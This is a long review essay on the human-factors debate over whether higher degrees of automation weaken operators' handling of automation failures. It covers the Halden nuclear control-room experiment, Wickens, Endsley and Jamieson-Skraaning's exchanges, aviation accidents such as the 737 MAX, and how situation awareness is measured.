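Airlines have had the same difficulty. In 2013 a joint working group of regulators and industry, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, reported on how pilots use automated systems to manage an aircraft's path. In a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, the group described airlines whose policies had defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using these policies in training and in flight, several airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed and rewrote the policies to let pilots choose the combination of features that suited the situation.

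A pilot can, for example, let the autopilot steer while setting engine power by hand, or steer by hand while the autothrottle sets the power. Neither arrangement is clearly more automated. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepted this reasoning in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, which remains in force. The FAA says levels of automation may be useful for communication but advises against defining them rigidly, except at the extremes where everything is on or everything is off. The guidance repeats much of the 2013 wording, so it is not an independent finding.

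The other report comes from oil and gas drilling. At an industry workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings reviewing two well-known lists of levels of automation. He asked whether anyone at the workshop found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman answered that the concept was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

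Other practitioners do use levels. The engineering association SAE adopted them for automated cars, and Kaber took this as evidence of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the SAE scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also intervene in driving. In regional safety guidance for aviation, ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, noted that some airlines had defined levels to help pilots choose among systems, but added that defining them was not enough. Jamieson and Skraaning describe practitioners as split.

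This testimony is good evidence that a single hierarchy can be a poor tool for writing policies or specifying designs. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than the workshop, because the airlines had tried the hierarchy in daily operations and changed their policies as a result. The workshop's silent audience may have included people who disagreed or who had never tried to use the concept.

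None of this shows whether people cope worse with failures when a machine does more. An airline can give up numbered levels of automation and still worry that its pilots are losing their manual skills. In the same report, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG warned that pilots who get used to automated modes and do not practice flying manually may become less able to return to more basic modes. It also found that some systems had become so reliable that crews saw little benefit in checking them thoroughly, which one airline called a "lack of suspicion". These observations do not come from a controlled comparison of degrees of automation, but they fit the trade-off better than the case against it.

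### The modest claim and the strong claim

Jamieson and Skraaning draw two conclusions of different strength. The modest one is that experiments in realistically complex settings have not yet shown a reliable pattern of effects from DOA on performance, workload or situation awareness. Consistent with this, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* advises practitioners in its abstract to be cautious about extending predictions from simple work to complex work, and researchers to put more resources into testing them there. The strong conclusion, which Wickens and colleagues quote from the same article, is that the model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their slides and warn that modeling levels of automation could mislead designers and result in unsafe systems.

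The evidence supports the modest claim that the trade-off has not been shown to extend to complex work. Predictions of the trade-off came mainly from simple tasks, and the Halden experiment did not show the expected drawbacks of more automation. Wickens and colleagues criticize this argument but accept much of it. They call it an open issue whether the model applies to complex work, and they ask for more research.

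To support the strong claim, Jamieson and Skraaning would have to show that the trade-off is absent in complex work or too small to affect a design decision, not just that it is unconfirmed. The Halden experiment cannot show this because it did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews. Even before it is confirmed, the lumberjack model gives designers a reason to test how crews respond when the most automated version of a system fails, and the test is worth doing even if the crews turn out to cope well.

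If the modest claim is right, someone choosing between versions of a procedure system cannot use the meta-analysis to settle the choice, but also cannot conclude that the most automated version is safe. A vendor who promises that crews will handle failures equally well with every version is also making a prediction about complex work, and has the same burden of testing it with real crews in a realistic simulator.

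## The case that the trade-off still stands

Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, defended the lumberjack model on fairly narrow grounds. They did not argue that anyone had demonstrated the trade-off in a control room. They argued that the Halden experiment was not a proper test of it, for five reasons:

1. The valve failed and the procedure software did not, so the crews never faced the kind of failure the model is about.
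2. IPAQ asked operators which process parameters mattered, not what values those parameters had while the fault developed.
3. Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' reports of out-of-the-loop difficulty.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance.

They also complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had attached caveats to studies that supported the model but not to studies that contradicted it. They still regarded the question as open and admired the attempt to test the model on professionals, since such studies could show whether the laboratory effects are as strong, weaker or absent in real work. If their objections are sound, the Halden result does not count against the model, and the evidence is the same as it was in 2014.

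In a 2024 commentary, Mica Endsley, who had run the 1995 navigation experiment with Kiris, largely agreed with four of the objections but rejected the one about the valve, because she thought the fault was representative of many real automation failures. She also argued that the question is settled, because laboratory research and a long record of accidents show that experienced operators lose track of what automated systems are doing in complex settings, sometimes with catastrophic results.

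Endsley added that a stuck valve was unlikely to surprise the crews after the first scenario. The model's defenders expect the trade-off to be largest the first time automation fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) explained that people respond especially badly to a first failure because it is totally unexpected. Only eight of the 32 runs at Halden were first encounters, an average of two for each degree of automation. In the later runs, even crews that had not learned the solution may have learned to expect a fault.

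### A claim about probability

Endsley's main logical objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack effect as deterministic. Automation works well much of the time and people often catch its mistakes, since otherwise nobody would install it. The lumberjack effect means only that more automation makes a bad response more likely, so a few experiments that don't find the effect cannot refute it.

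A small experiment can easily miss such an effect. Suppose crews overlook a certain fault 20 percent of the time at the lowest degree of automation and 40 percent of the time at the highest, and researchers test eight crews at each degree. In about 27 percent of such experiments, the crews with more automation will overlook the fault no more often than the others. The meta-analysis contains the same kind of variation. Four of its nine studies of failure performance did not find that it got worse as automation increased, but the average was still in that direction.

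Jamieson and Skraaning replied in 2024 that many factors may well influence the effect, but that the lumberjack model includes none of them. They thought the model's supporters could rescue it either by demonstrating the effect in representative settings or by amending the model. Listing factors that might have hidden the effect in one experiment does neither, and they thought it only confirmed that universal predictions are a problem in complex work.

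Endsley is right that a handful of null results cannot refute a claim about probability, but some possible set of results must count against it. If its supporters can explain away every null result by pointing to a clear display or an undemanding task, while counting every positive result in their favor, the claim cannot be tested. They can avoid this by stating before an experiment which conditions should weaken the effect. Endsley did not invent her conditions to explain the Halden results, since she cites experiments on task type and competing tasks published between 1999 and 2004. But she applied them to Halden only after the results were known, and she offered them as possible explanations without estimating how much each should reduce the effect.

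The model has already begun to change in the way Jamieson and Skraaning asked. In his NASA talk, Wickens ended his five-step lumberjack argument by saying that transparency can reduce the harm when automation fails. He used "transparency" to mean an explanation of what the automation is doing and why, or a clear view of the raw data it is processing. With this step, the model no longer predicts the same loss for every system with a given degree of automation.

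### What the accident record can show

Endsley's evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from aviation. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 that involved automation. Endsley classified them by the kind of trouble the crew had:

- 58 percent involved being out of the loop or having poor situation awareness;
- 36 percent involved difficulty in directing the automation;
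- 27 percent involved confusion about what it was doing.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some cases involved more than one problem. One of the figures must be slightly off, because no whole number of cases out of 26 comes to 36 percent.

The case that best fits the lumberjack account is a 1985 incident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, and its corrections hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive before the crew recovered. Professional training and long experience do not guarantee that a crew will keep track of what a machine is doing. Wickens and colleagues noted that accident and incident reports often point to the factors in their model as potential causes.

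Showing the lumberjack effect, however, requires comparing degrees of automation, and the accident list has no matching set of less automated flights. It also doesn't count the failures that crews handled well. Gawron presents the cases as examples of human-factors problems on the flight deck, so they were included because they involved automation trouble.

Testing the prediction requires knowing what share of automation failures crews mishandle at each degree of automation. Suppose crews with a highly automated system mishandle 15 of 1,000 failures, and crews with a simpler system mishandle 15 of 500. Each system would add 15 accidents to the list, even though crews with the simpler system were twice as likely to mishandle a failure. If the numbers of failures were reversed, the list would be the same, but crews with the highly automated system would be twice as likely to mishandle a failure,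 and the lumberjack prediction would be correct.

Research on partly automated cars has run into the same problem. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* discusses popular videos of drivers asleep while the car drives itself. Such videos cannot show whether the same drivers would also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and run off the road. The study's data, which included a strong control condition, suggested that automation may cause less fatigue than the videos imply.

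Many of the aviation cases also have little to do with the degree of automation. Before a fatal crash at Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 apparently selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A clearer control panel might have prevented the mistake without changing how much was automated. Endsley counts such confusion as part of the lumberjack effect. The accidents support the effect well if it is defined that broadly, but it then amounts to the claim that badly designed automation causes accidents, which Jamieson and Skraaning do not dispute.

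The shares also depend on who does the sorting and how. Gawron reproduces a 1995 tally by Funk, Lyall and Riley of problems with flight-deck automation, drawn from research literature, accident and incident reports and a survey of experts. Pilots being out of the loop accounted for only 2 percent of the citations and reduced situation awareness for another 2 percent, while poorly designed interfaces accounted for 23 percent. Funk and colleagues counted citations and Endsley counted cases, so the figures can both be correct, but they give very different impressions of what usually goes wrong. Endsley's cases are also old, with 24 of the 26 dating from before 1997.

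*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) analyzed US accident records from 1983 to 1999 and found that automation problems did not contribute significantly to the total number of accidents, while mechanical problems did (p = .04). This is weak evidence against Endsley because the published statistics imply only 16 data points, and an analysis of accident totals cannot show whether crews handled failures worse when they had more automation.

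The accident record is therefore good evidence that the problem exists among professionals and can be deadly. It does not show that the problem grows with the degree of automation, and it provides little evidence about nuclear control rooms, where events usually unfold more slowly than on a landing approach.

### Why a checklist might escape the effect

Endsley named several conditions that make the drawbacks of automation larger or smaller, and argued that the conditions in the Halden task made them smaller.

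One relevant difference between tasks is whether they require continuous control. In flying or driving, the situation changes from second to second, and a person who takes over needs to know the current values and how fast they are changing. A procedure consists of separate steps. If it stops, the operator can see which steps are complete and has some time to find out why the next one has not started. At Halden, the interruption was a clue to the open valve. The 747 crew had no such interruption because the autopilot kept compensating. Endsley also cited evidence that the drawbacks are greater when automation lines up tasks in advance.

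The trade-off also depends on the display. Many experiments have found that transparent displays reduce or remove the drawbacks of automation, and Endsley suggested that the Halden procedure system may simply have made clear what it was doing. Operators rated the more automated versions poorly, which gives some reason to doubt this, but a display can be unpleasant to work with and still show enough for a crew to find a stuck valve.

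The sharpest dispute was over competition from other tasks. Endsley concluded that situation awareness varies more under high automation, rising when people use their freed attention to follow the process and falling when other work draws it away. She believed that the Halden crews had no competing tasks. If so, her account would roughly predict a rise in their situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning called this description of the experiment grossly incorrect. They replied that crews in a realistic simulation watch the whole plant for deviations while diagnosing and resolving several problems that develop at the same time.

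They are clearly right about the experiment as a whole. Endsley has a better case for the periodic test, which took place before the disturbance began. The crew still had to monitor the plant, but this was the quietest part of the scenario, and three people can divide the work, unlike a student alone at a screen. The crew therefore had the fewest competing demands on its attention when it first had a chance to notice the fault, and many more later, when the fault mattered more.

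The correction also weakens Endsley's explanation of the IPAQ result. If competing tasks cancel the benefit of attention freed by automation, and the crews had plenty of competing tasks, their scores should not have risen. Her explanation must then rely on the other conditions or on her doubts about the measure.

### Laboratory tests since 2014

Later laboratory studies do not always find the predicted drawbacks of higher automation either. In 2020, Tatasciore and colleagues had students keep track of other vessels in a simulated submarine task. Low automation gathered and analyzed information, while high automation recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation unexpectedly or made it give wrong advice. High automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. Compared with low automation, it did not further reduce situation awareness or make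 students worse at returning to manual work.

This result complicates both sides' arguments. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, the benefits appeared without the extra drawbacks. But the participants were students doing a simplified task, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model makes useful predictions in that setting. A null result at Halden could therefore have causes other than the complexity of nuclear work.

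A larger experiment at the University of Western Australia did find a drawback to higher-degree automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control, with 102 at each degree of automation. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off, and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. The lower-degree aid highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

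Each student worked through three 30-minute scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. In both groups the automation missed the same six conflicts, and the student had to notice and resolve them. Students with the lower-degree aid resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The students had competing tasks throughout, which is one of Endsley's conditions for automation to impair performance. But the lower-degree group had been judging conflicts themselves all session, while the other group had left most of that work to the software. Recent practice could explain some of the difference in speed, even if both groups were equally aware of the traffic.

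The experiment gives less support to the idea that people respond badly because they trust the automation too much. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes to ask students about their trust, workload and fatigue. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts after reporting more trust than they usually did, and fewer after reporting more workload or fatigue. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust led to slower responses.

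An aid that misses one conflict in five is also far less reliable than anything a nuclear plant would normally accept. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes the "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. If so, experiments with frequent failures may understate the harm from a rare one.

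Wickens described an experiment, published in 2014, that more closely simulated a rare failure. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm past hazards to a target, using a simplified version of a NASA training task. Some worked manually, while others had an on-screen line showing the correct path. In the most automated condition, an autopilot followed that line. Participants practiced for several hours and then completed six trials with flawless automation. On the seventh trial, the researchers entered wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning that the arm was close to a hazard.

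The autopilot gave the best routine performance and the worst performance on the seventh trial. The line alone also improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong. This is the full lumberjack pattern on a true first failure. The automation was working as designed on bad information, so the laboratory effect is not limited to software that breaks down.

Wickens also reported on research by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore that tested whether a better display could reduce the drop in performance when automation fails. The 48 participants all had some experience of air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After a period of reliable advice, it recommended sending an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an additional display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The first failure caused a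 large drop in performance among those without the side view and a much smaller one among those with it. Participants with the side view also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

Wickens interpreted this as evidence that the display helped by improving situation awareness. That is plausible, but the side view also showed directly that the recommended climb was unsafe, so it may have helped people check the advice without improving their overall situation awareness. Wickens acknowledged that a correlation between situation awareness and performance when the automation failed does not prove that one causes the other.

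Trapsilawati's research also left out the comparison at the center of the lumberjack effect, because only the decision aid failed. Wickens said researchers still needed to run the full experiment, in which an aid that only helps people assess the situation also fails, to see whether a clear display closes the gap between the two degrees of automation.

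## What counts as a failure of automation

In the Halden experiment, a relief valve stuck open during a routine test, and the procedure software could not go on to the next step. Wickens and colleagues attribute the failure to the plant rather than the software, and say the experiment therefore never tested the lumberjack model's prediction about automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning say that, from the operator's point of view, automation has failed if it cannot do its job, even if nothing is wrong with the software. Endsley agrees with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point, though she disputes most of their other claims.

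### Why the definition changes the prediction

According to Wickens and colleagues, it would have counted as a failure if, for example, the procedure system had suddenly become unavailable, suggested wrong steps, or left the crew uninformed about a critical state of the relief system. At Halden, the software stopped because the plant was not ready for the next step, which is less clearly a failure.

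An aid that keeps working during a plant fault may well help the crew. A crew that runs the test by hand has to check that every relief valve has closed, and can misread or skip one. If software runs the test and stops at an unmet condition, the crew has a reason to investigate. If that is how the crews found the fault, more automation should have left their performance unharmed or even improved it, which Wickens and colleagues thought plausible.

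If the stop counts as an automation failure, the model predicts the opposite. A crew that has left the valves to the software is less aware of which ones have opened and closed. When the software stops, this crew has to take over a half-finished test and should take longer to find the fault than a crew that has operated the valves itself.

Both effects could occur together. Suppose that losing track of the test slows the most automated crews by 40 seconds, and that the software's stop shortens their search by 40 seconds. Their average response time would then match the manual crews' average, even though automation had affected them in two ways. The lack of a significant performance effect at Halden is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with automation having no effect.

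Wickens and colleagues suggested that the choice of failure might also explain why situation awareness did not fall. This is less convincing, because in their model operators lose awareness while the automation is still working, so what breaks afterward should not matter much. The best argument for their suggestion is that operators filled in the questionnaire after the scenario, when their work on the fault could have influenced their answers.

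### Where the model's defenders have drawn the line

Wickens has not always limited automation failure to the support system itself. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, he and Angelina Sebok took a broader view in 2017, counting any unexpected behavior of the automation as a failure. Wickens and Sebok also both signed the 2020 critique of the Halden experiment. A procedure system that stops partway through a routine test would probably surprise its crew, at least the first time, and so would count as a failure under the 2017 view.

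Wrong coordinates also counted as an automation failure in the robotic-arm experiment that Wickens described to NASA, although the fault was outside the software. The experiment differs from the Halden valve case in how the automation responded to the fault. The autopilot steered the arm toward a table, whereas the procedure software in the Halden case stopped.

The objection to the Halden experiment is therefore stronger if it concerns what the automation did rather than which part broke. Automation that acts on wrong information about the plant can mislead a crew that relies on it. If it instead stops because the plant is not in the required state, the crew is left with unfinished work but also has a clue about the plant's state.

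### A narrow definition and a broad one

Skraaning and Jamieson explained what they count as a failure of automation in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, which appeared online in 2023. According to Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, they objected that one existing definition is too narrow because it counts only failures of the support system, and that another is too broad because it counts any human misconception about automation.

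Both definitions cause problems for research. Under the narrow one, investigators could have to say that an aircraft's automation had not failed even though its actions caused a crash. Under the broad one, two experiments on "automation failure" might have almost nothing in common, since one could involve a dead computer and the other a badly trained operator. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a definition that covered the range of failures operators meet at work but was specific enough for researchers to agree on what they were studying.

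They started from airline accidents, including the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How sound software brought down two aircraft

In the 737 MAX crashes of Lion Air in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in 2019, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the designers meant MCAS to lower the nose when the aircraft was in or near a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The original version acted when a sensor showed that this angle was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the wing flaps were fully retracted.

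The accidents then developed in four steps:

1. From the start of the flight, a faulty sensor showed a high angle, although the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally.
2. The instrument fault also set off many alarms and errors on other displays, and the pilots were busy trying to diagnose them.
3. Once the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, all three conditions held, and MCAS adjusted the aircraft's trim nose-down for 8.5 seconds.
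4. The false reading continued, so MCAS repeated the command for as long as the other two conditions also held.

Designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, in which the trim keeps moving without a command from the pilots. They did not foresee how many other problems the crew would be dealing with by the time MCAS acted.

Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person who saw the sensor's signal would have suspected the sensor, because an aircraft does not stall all the way through a successful climb. MCAS had no such check, and the pilots' instruments did not show the angle. To act, Boeing's revised version also requires that the aircraft's two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and that MCAS has not already acted during the same episode.

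In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) describes the automation in these accidents as working exactly as designed but still failing, because unreliable input made it uncontrollable. This is hard to dispute, since a definition that counts only the sensor as having failed leaves out the automation the pilots were fighting.

The accidents are good evidence against the narrow definition, but they do not settle the argument about Halden, because MCAS acted on a false reading and made the situation worse, whereas the procedure software stopped because a valve really was open.

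### Elementary failures, systemic failures and breakdowns

Skraaning and Jamieson sorted automation failures by mechanism, meaning a recognizable pattern in how equipment, software and people work badly, alone or together. They kept the mechanism separate from what triggered the event and from how the operators responded. Three of their categories cover problems that automation creates for people, and a fourth covers other human and organizational problems.

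| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Something in the automation itself breaks or contains an error | The automation loses its power supply |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation runs as designed, but bad inputs, other systems or conditions it was not built for defeat it | A faulty sensor activates MCAS |
| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design makes the automation hard to follow or direct | An automatic system enters a mode that its operators do not expect or cannot see |
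| Human and organizational slips and misconceptions | People set up, understand or manage the automation badly | A crew switches off an automatic function by accident |

An accident can belong to more than one category. On a fatal Turkish Airlines flight, the automatic throttle wrongly switched to the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power. Skraaning and Jamieson classify this both as a systemic failure, because the automation was working outside the conditions it was designed for, and as an interaction breakdown, because the mode was unexpected or hidden.

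The borders between categories are also uncertain. Skraaning's slides classify faulty sensors that trigger erratic automation as a systemic failure. Yet Skraaning and Jamieson classify the loss of reliable airspeed readings on Midwest Express Flight 490, caused by ice on the instruments, as an elementary failure. Perhaps they saw this as a simple loss of function, but someone else could easily have grouped it with the 737 MAX.

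The psychologist Shayne Loft asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden faults in the automation's logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by hidden modes. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, while faults in logic are accidents. An engineer with access to the design documents can use this distinction, but an operator faced with inexplicable machine behavior cannot, so it is not obvious that the two kinds of failure would affect performance differently.

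The Halden valve case is also hard to classify under this scheme. The systemic failures in Skraaning's slides include automation that keeps working toward its usual goals because it has not detected a failed component, and automation that hides such a failure. The procedure software did neither, since it stopped when the plant did not meet its conditions. A closer match might be automation that works as intended but outside its design basis, the set of conditions its designers planned for. But the software checks plant conditions before the next step, so its designers seem to have planned for this sort of fault.

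Jamieson and Skraaning could instead call the stop a loss of automatic function. But in their scheme, loss of function marks an elementary failure, which originates in the automation itself, and the software here was sound. They have a good case that automation failure includes more than broken software, but they would need a further argument to show that it includes software that stops correctly.

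### What the commentaries added

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited responses to the article and received fifteen. Van Paassen and colleagues gave the best support for Jamieson and Skraaning's view of the valve. They argued that operators care about what the automation does for them, and so see any loss of its support as a failure of the automation, even if sensors and actuators are technically not part of it. By this standard the stuck valve counts, because the crew's procedure system no longer advanced the procedure.

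This standard describes the operators' experience well, but it is less useful for testing the lumberjack model. Two crews might both report an automation failure even if one had a blank screen and the other had software that stopped at the step that revealed the fault. The crews would need to use their knowledge of the plant differently, and more automation could hurt one crew and help the other.

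Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behavior, both when automation fails and when it performs as designed but still contributes to an accident. For the Halden valve, this shifts attention from the software's status to its display. If the automation stopped without explanation, the crew would have to search for the cause, while a message naming the open valve would spare them much of the diagnosis. Skraaning and Jamieson found this focus too limiting and wanted researchers to understand recurring failures before trying to prevent or mitigate them.

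In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) questioned whether systemic failures belong to the automation at all. If an organization never tested its equipment with a broken sensor, it might deserve more blame than the equipment. Chiou worried that investigators would examine the technology when a problem is labeled "automation failure" and the operators when it is labeled "human performance challenges", but that neither label would lead them to the managers or regulators who knew of the danger. She proposed overlapping labels instead of mutually exclusive ones, so that the people responsible for different parts of a system would have to solve a problem together.

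Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they did not intend to assign blame, though they reworded some entries to avoid implying it. They also resisted calls to include more organizational factors in the definition. A weak safety culture is much harder to reproduce in a simulator experiment than a broken sensor, and a definition that covers every bad outcome gives experimenters little guidance.

Emilie Roth's commentary added a nuclear case, the Fukushima Daiichi accidents of 2011. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Roth described "race" conditions in the automation there, in which the outcome depends on the order of events, and "corner" conditions, in which rare circumstances combine. These conditions led to different outcomes in similar plants hit by the same disaster. Systemic failures therefore occur in nuclear plants too, which matters for an argument that otherwise relies heavily on aircraft.

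### Does the type of failure change how people respond?

The most important objection for experiments came from Endsley, who said there was no evidence that people respond differently to the types of failure on the list. If they don't, experimenters can use whichever type is easiest to stage, and the existing laboratory results are only slightly weaker for having used a few types. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that they had no such evidence yet and said they were trying to collect it.

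Cooke described an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which three-member teams photographed targets with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member, a confederate of the experimenters, played an autonomous machine. In some cases, part of a display stopped providing location information. In others, the supposed machine failed in ways such as misunderstanding its teammates' requests.

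The two human participants worked around the display failures by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed machine failed, the only remedy was to keep repeating the request. Many teams gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault because they were new to the task and thought the machine should know better.

So people can respond very differently to different failures. But the failures also differed in how easily a team could compensate for them, since a team can replace missing location data by talking but cannot easily replace a member who controls part of the work. The experiment also did not compare sound software with broken software, which is the distinction at issue in the Halden dispute.

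### How rarely experiments include systemic failures

Kanaan and Donmez used the categories to sort the failures in research on automated driving. As Skraaning and Jamieson report it, their review covered 164 studies and placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy:

- 82 involved interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode;
- 22 involved takeover scenarios that elementary failures could have caused;
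- two involved systemic failures.

The percentages quoted with these figures do not all match. The review gives 82 as 88 percent of the studies, which is right only if the total is 93, not 164, because 82 is half of 164. It gives 22 as 20 percent, but 22 out of 93 is 24 percent. The three counts also add up to 106, 13 more than the number of events, so either some events went into more than one category or one of the figures is wrong. The main finding still holds, because two out of 93 is about 2 percent and no likely correction would make systemic failures common.

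The review supported Skraaning and Jamieson's claim that experiments use only a few types of failure. However, they had also suggested that researchers almost always use a sudden and unexplained loss of function, and the review found this to be much less common in driving research than hidden modes. The exact split depends on judgment, because a car that hands control back without warning could have a broken component or a badly designed mode, and it may not be possible to tell which from a short description of the experiment.

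Kanaan and Donmez suggested several reasons for the lack of variety. Researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, and they may lack the resources to build realistic failures. Some research questions do not require different types of failure, and familiar scenarios are convenient. Their review concerns driving and does not reclassify the 18 studies behind the lumberjack model, so it does not show how many of those used systemic failures.

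None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual experimental failures as representative of real work, and Skraaning and Jamieson called this silence conspicuous. The silence alone is weak evidence, because the journal had asked for responses to an article on how to define failure, which is a different question. But several commentators explicitly agreed that the usual failures are unrepresentative. Loft said this criticism applied to his own research too, and added that experiments usually present a fixed number of random failures.

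### The new experiments at Halden

Skraaning, Jamieson and their colleagues have since begun to study systemic failures directly. Their rejoinder to the commentaries cites reports on this work from 2022 and 2023. They planned to find out whether such failures cause trouble for operators in realistic simulations and then, if the trouble raised safety concerns, to look for remedies.

Skraaning describes the setting as a compact laboratory called HAMMSAT, with a simulator of one small modular reactor, a type with much lower output than a conventional reactor. Operators work alone, using the displays and automatic functions that came with the simulator. In the slides' example of a systemic failure, automatic systems keep operating toward their targets despite faults elsewhere in the plant, mask those faults from the operator and counteract each other.

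This is much closer to the 737 MAX than the stuck valve was. An operator may see a steady reading and conclude that all is well, when a controller is compensating for a fault and will soon reach the limit of what it can correct. The automation would then be partly why the operator missed the problem, even if its software was correct.

IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025), the program of a conference held that May, lists a talk by Skraaning, Daniel Odéen and Jamieson on operators' responses to systemic automation failure in the second HAMMSAT experiment. The program gives only the talk's title, authors and report number (HTOR-088), and Skraaning's 2024 slides describe the experiments' design and purpose but not their results.

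Even clear results might not settle the argument about the lumberjack model. According to the slides, the researchers want to learn how systemic failures affect operators and what might help them. To test the trade-off, they would also have to vary the degree of automation, and a simulator used with its built-in automatic functions may not allow much variation. Testing operators one at a time also removes the colleagues who might notice a fault in a real control room. If operators handled hidden faults badly at a single degree of automation, designers would learn that such faults are dangerous, but not whether a less automated plant would be safer.

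### A failure that both sides could accept

A decisive test needs a failure that satisfies both definitions, and a small change to the valve scenario would provide one. A relief valve would stick open while its position sensor wrongly showed it as closed. The procedure software would read the sensor, mark the step as complete and start the next one.

This failure meets Wickens and colleagues' criteria because the software leaves the crew uninformed about a critical state of the relief system and takes them to a step that the plant is not ready for. It also meets Jamieson and Skraaning's criteria because the software runs as designed but fails due to a bad input. Making the software unavailable would be simpler, but a blank screen would make the failure obvious, so the simulation would test how well crews take over but not whether they notice that something is wrong.

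Crews in the manual condition would have to see the same false valve position. Otherwise they would have better information as well as less automation, and the researchers could not tell which had helped them. Every crew would also need other evidence that the valve was open, such as falling pressure. The experiment could then measure how long each crew kept believing the sensor.

The researchers should also run the original version, in which the sensor is correct and the software stops. If Wickens and colleagues are right, more automation should delay crews when the sensor is wrong, but do no harm or even help when it is correct. If an experiment large enough to detect a delay that mattered found that more automation caused none even with the false sensor, the model's defenders could no longer object that only the valve had failed.

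## How situation awareness and operators' own reports were measured

The researchers at Halden used a questionnaire, IPAQ, to ask operators after the simulation which process parameters had mattered. They did not ask whether crews believed the relief valve was open. Operators agreed with the experts more often as the degree of automation rose, but critics doubt that IPAQ measured the kind of situation awareness (SA) that the lumberjack model is about.

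### From eight ratings to a score

Operators rated the importance of eight parameters from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important), but the researchers recorded only whether each rating agreed with the experts' judgment. Suppose the experts consider reactor pressure important and the temperature of a cooling circuit unimportant, and a rating of 4 or more counts as "important". An operator who rates the pressure 6 and the temperature 1 would agree with the experts on both, but so would an operator who hardly distinguishes between them, rating them 4 and 3.

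Loft criticized this two-way score in a 2024 commentary, believing that operators had only two answers to choose from. Skraaning and Jamieson explained that the researchers had considered subtracting one rating from the other but found the results operationally misleading. They also questioned whether averages of two-way items behave differently from averages of items with finer scales.

IPAQ has only eight items, and that defense is fair only when a test has many. An operator who guessed every time, with an even chance of being right, would agree with the experts on four parameters on average and on six or more about one time in seven. Chance variation this large makes a real difference between conditions harder to detect, though it would not make scores rise steadily with automation.

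### Knowing that a valve matters and knowing that it is open

Freeze-probe measures test what operators know about the plant at a particular moment. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes the procedure: the experimenter stops the simulation at a random point, blanks the displays and asks questions, then checks the answers against the state of the simulation. The most widely used version is SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. In the nuclear task in *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), participants answered SAGAT questions by writing down the approximate range of pressures and temperatures and the state of key switches, valves and pumps. They also had to identify the accident and locate the fault.

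Wickens and colleagues illustrated how this differs from IPAQ by noting that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. If an operator gave the relief valves a 6 but wrongly believed that all of them had closed, IPAQ would record agreement with the experts, while a freeze probe would record a mistake. Only an operator who knows that a valve is open has a reason to close its block valve, so the freeze probe comes closer to measuring the knowledge relevant to the lumberjack model.

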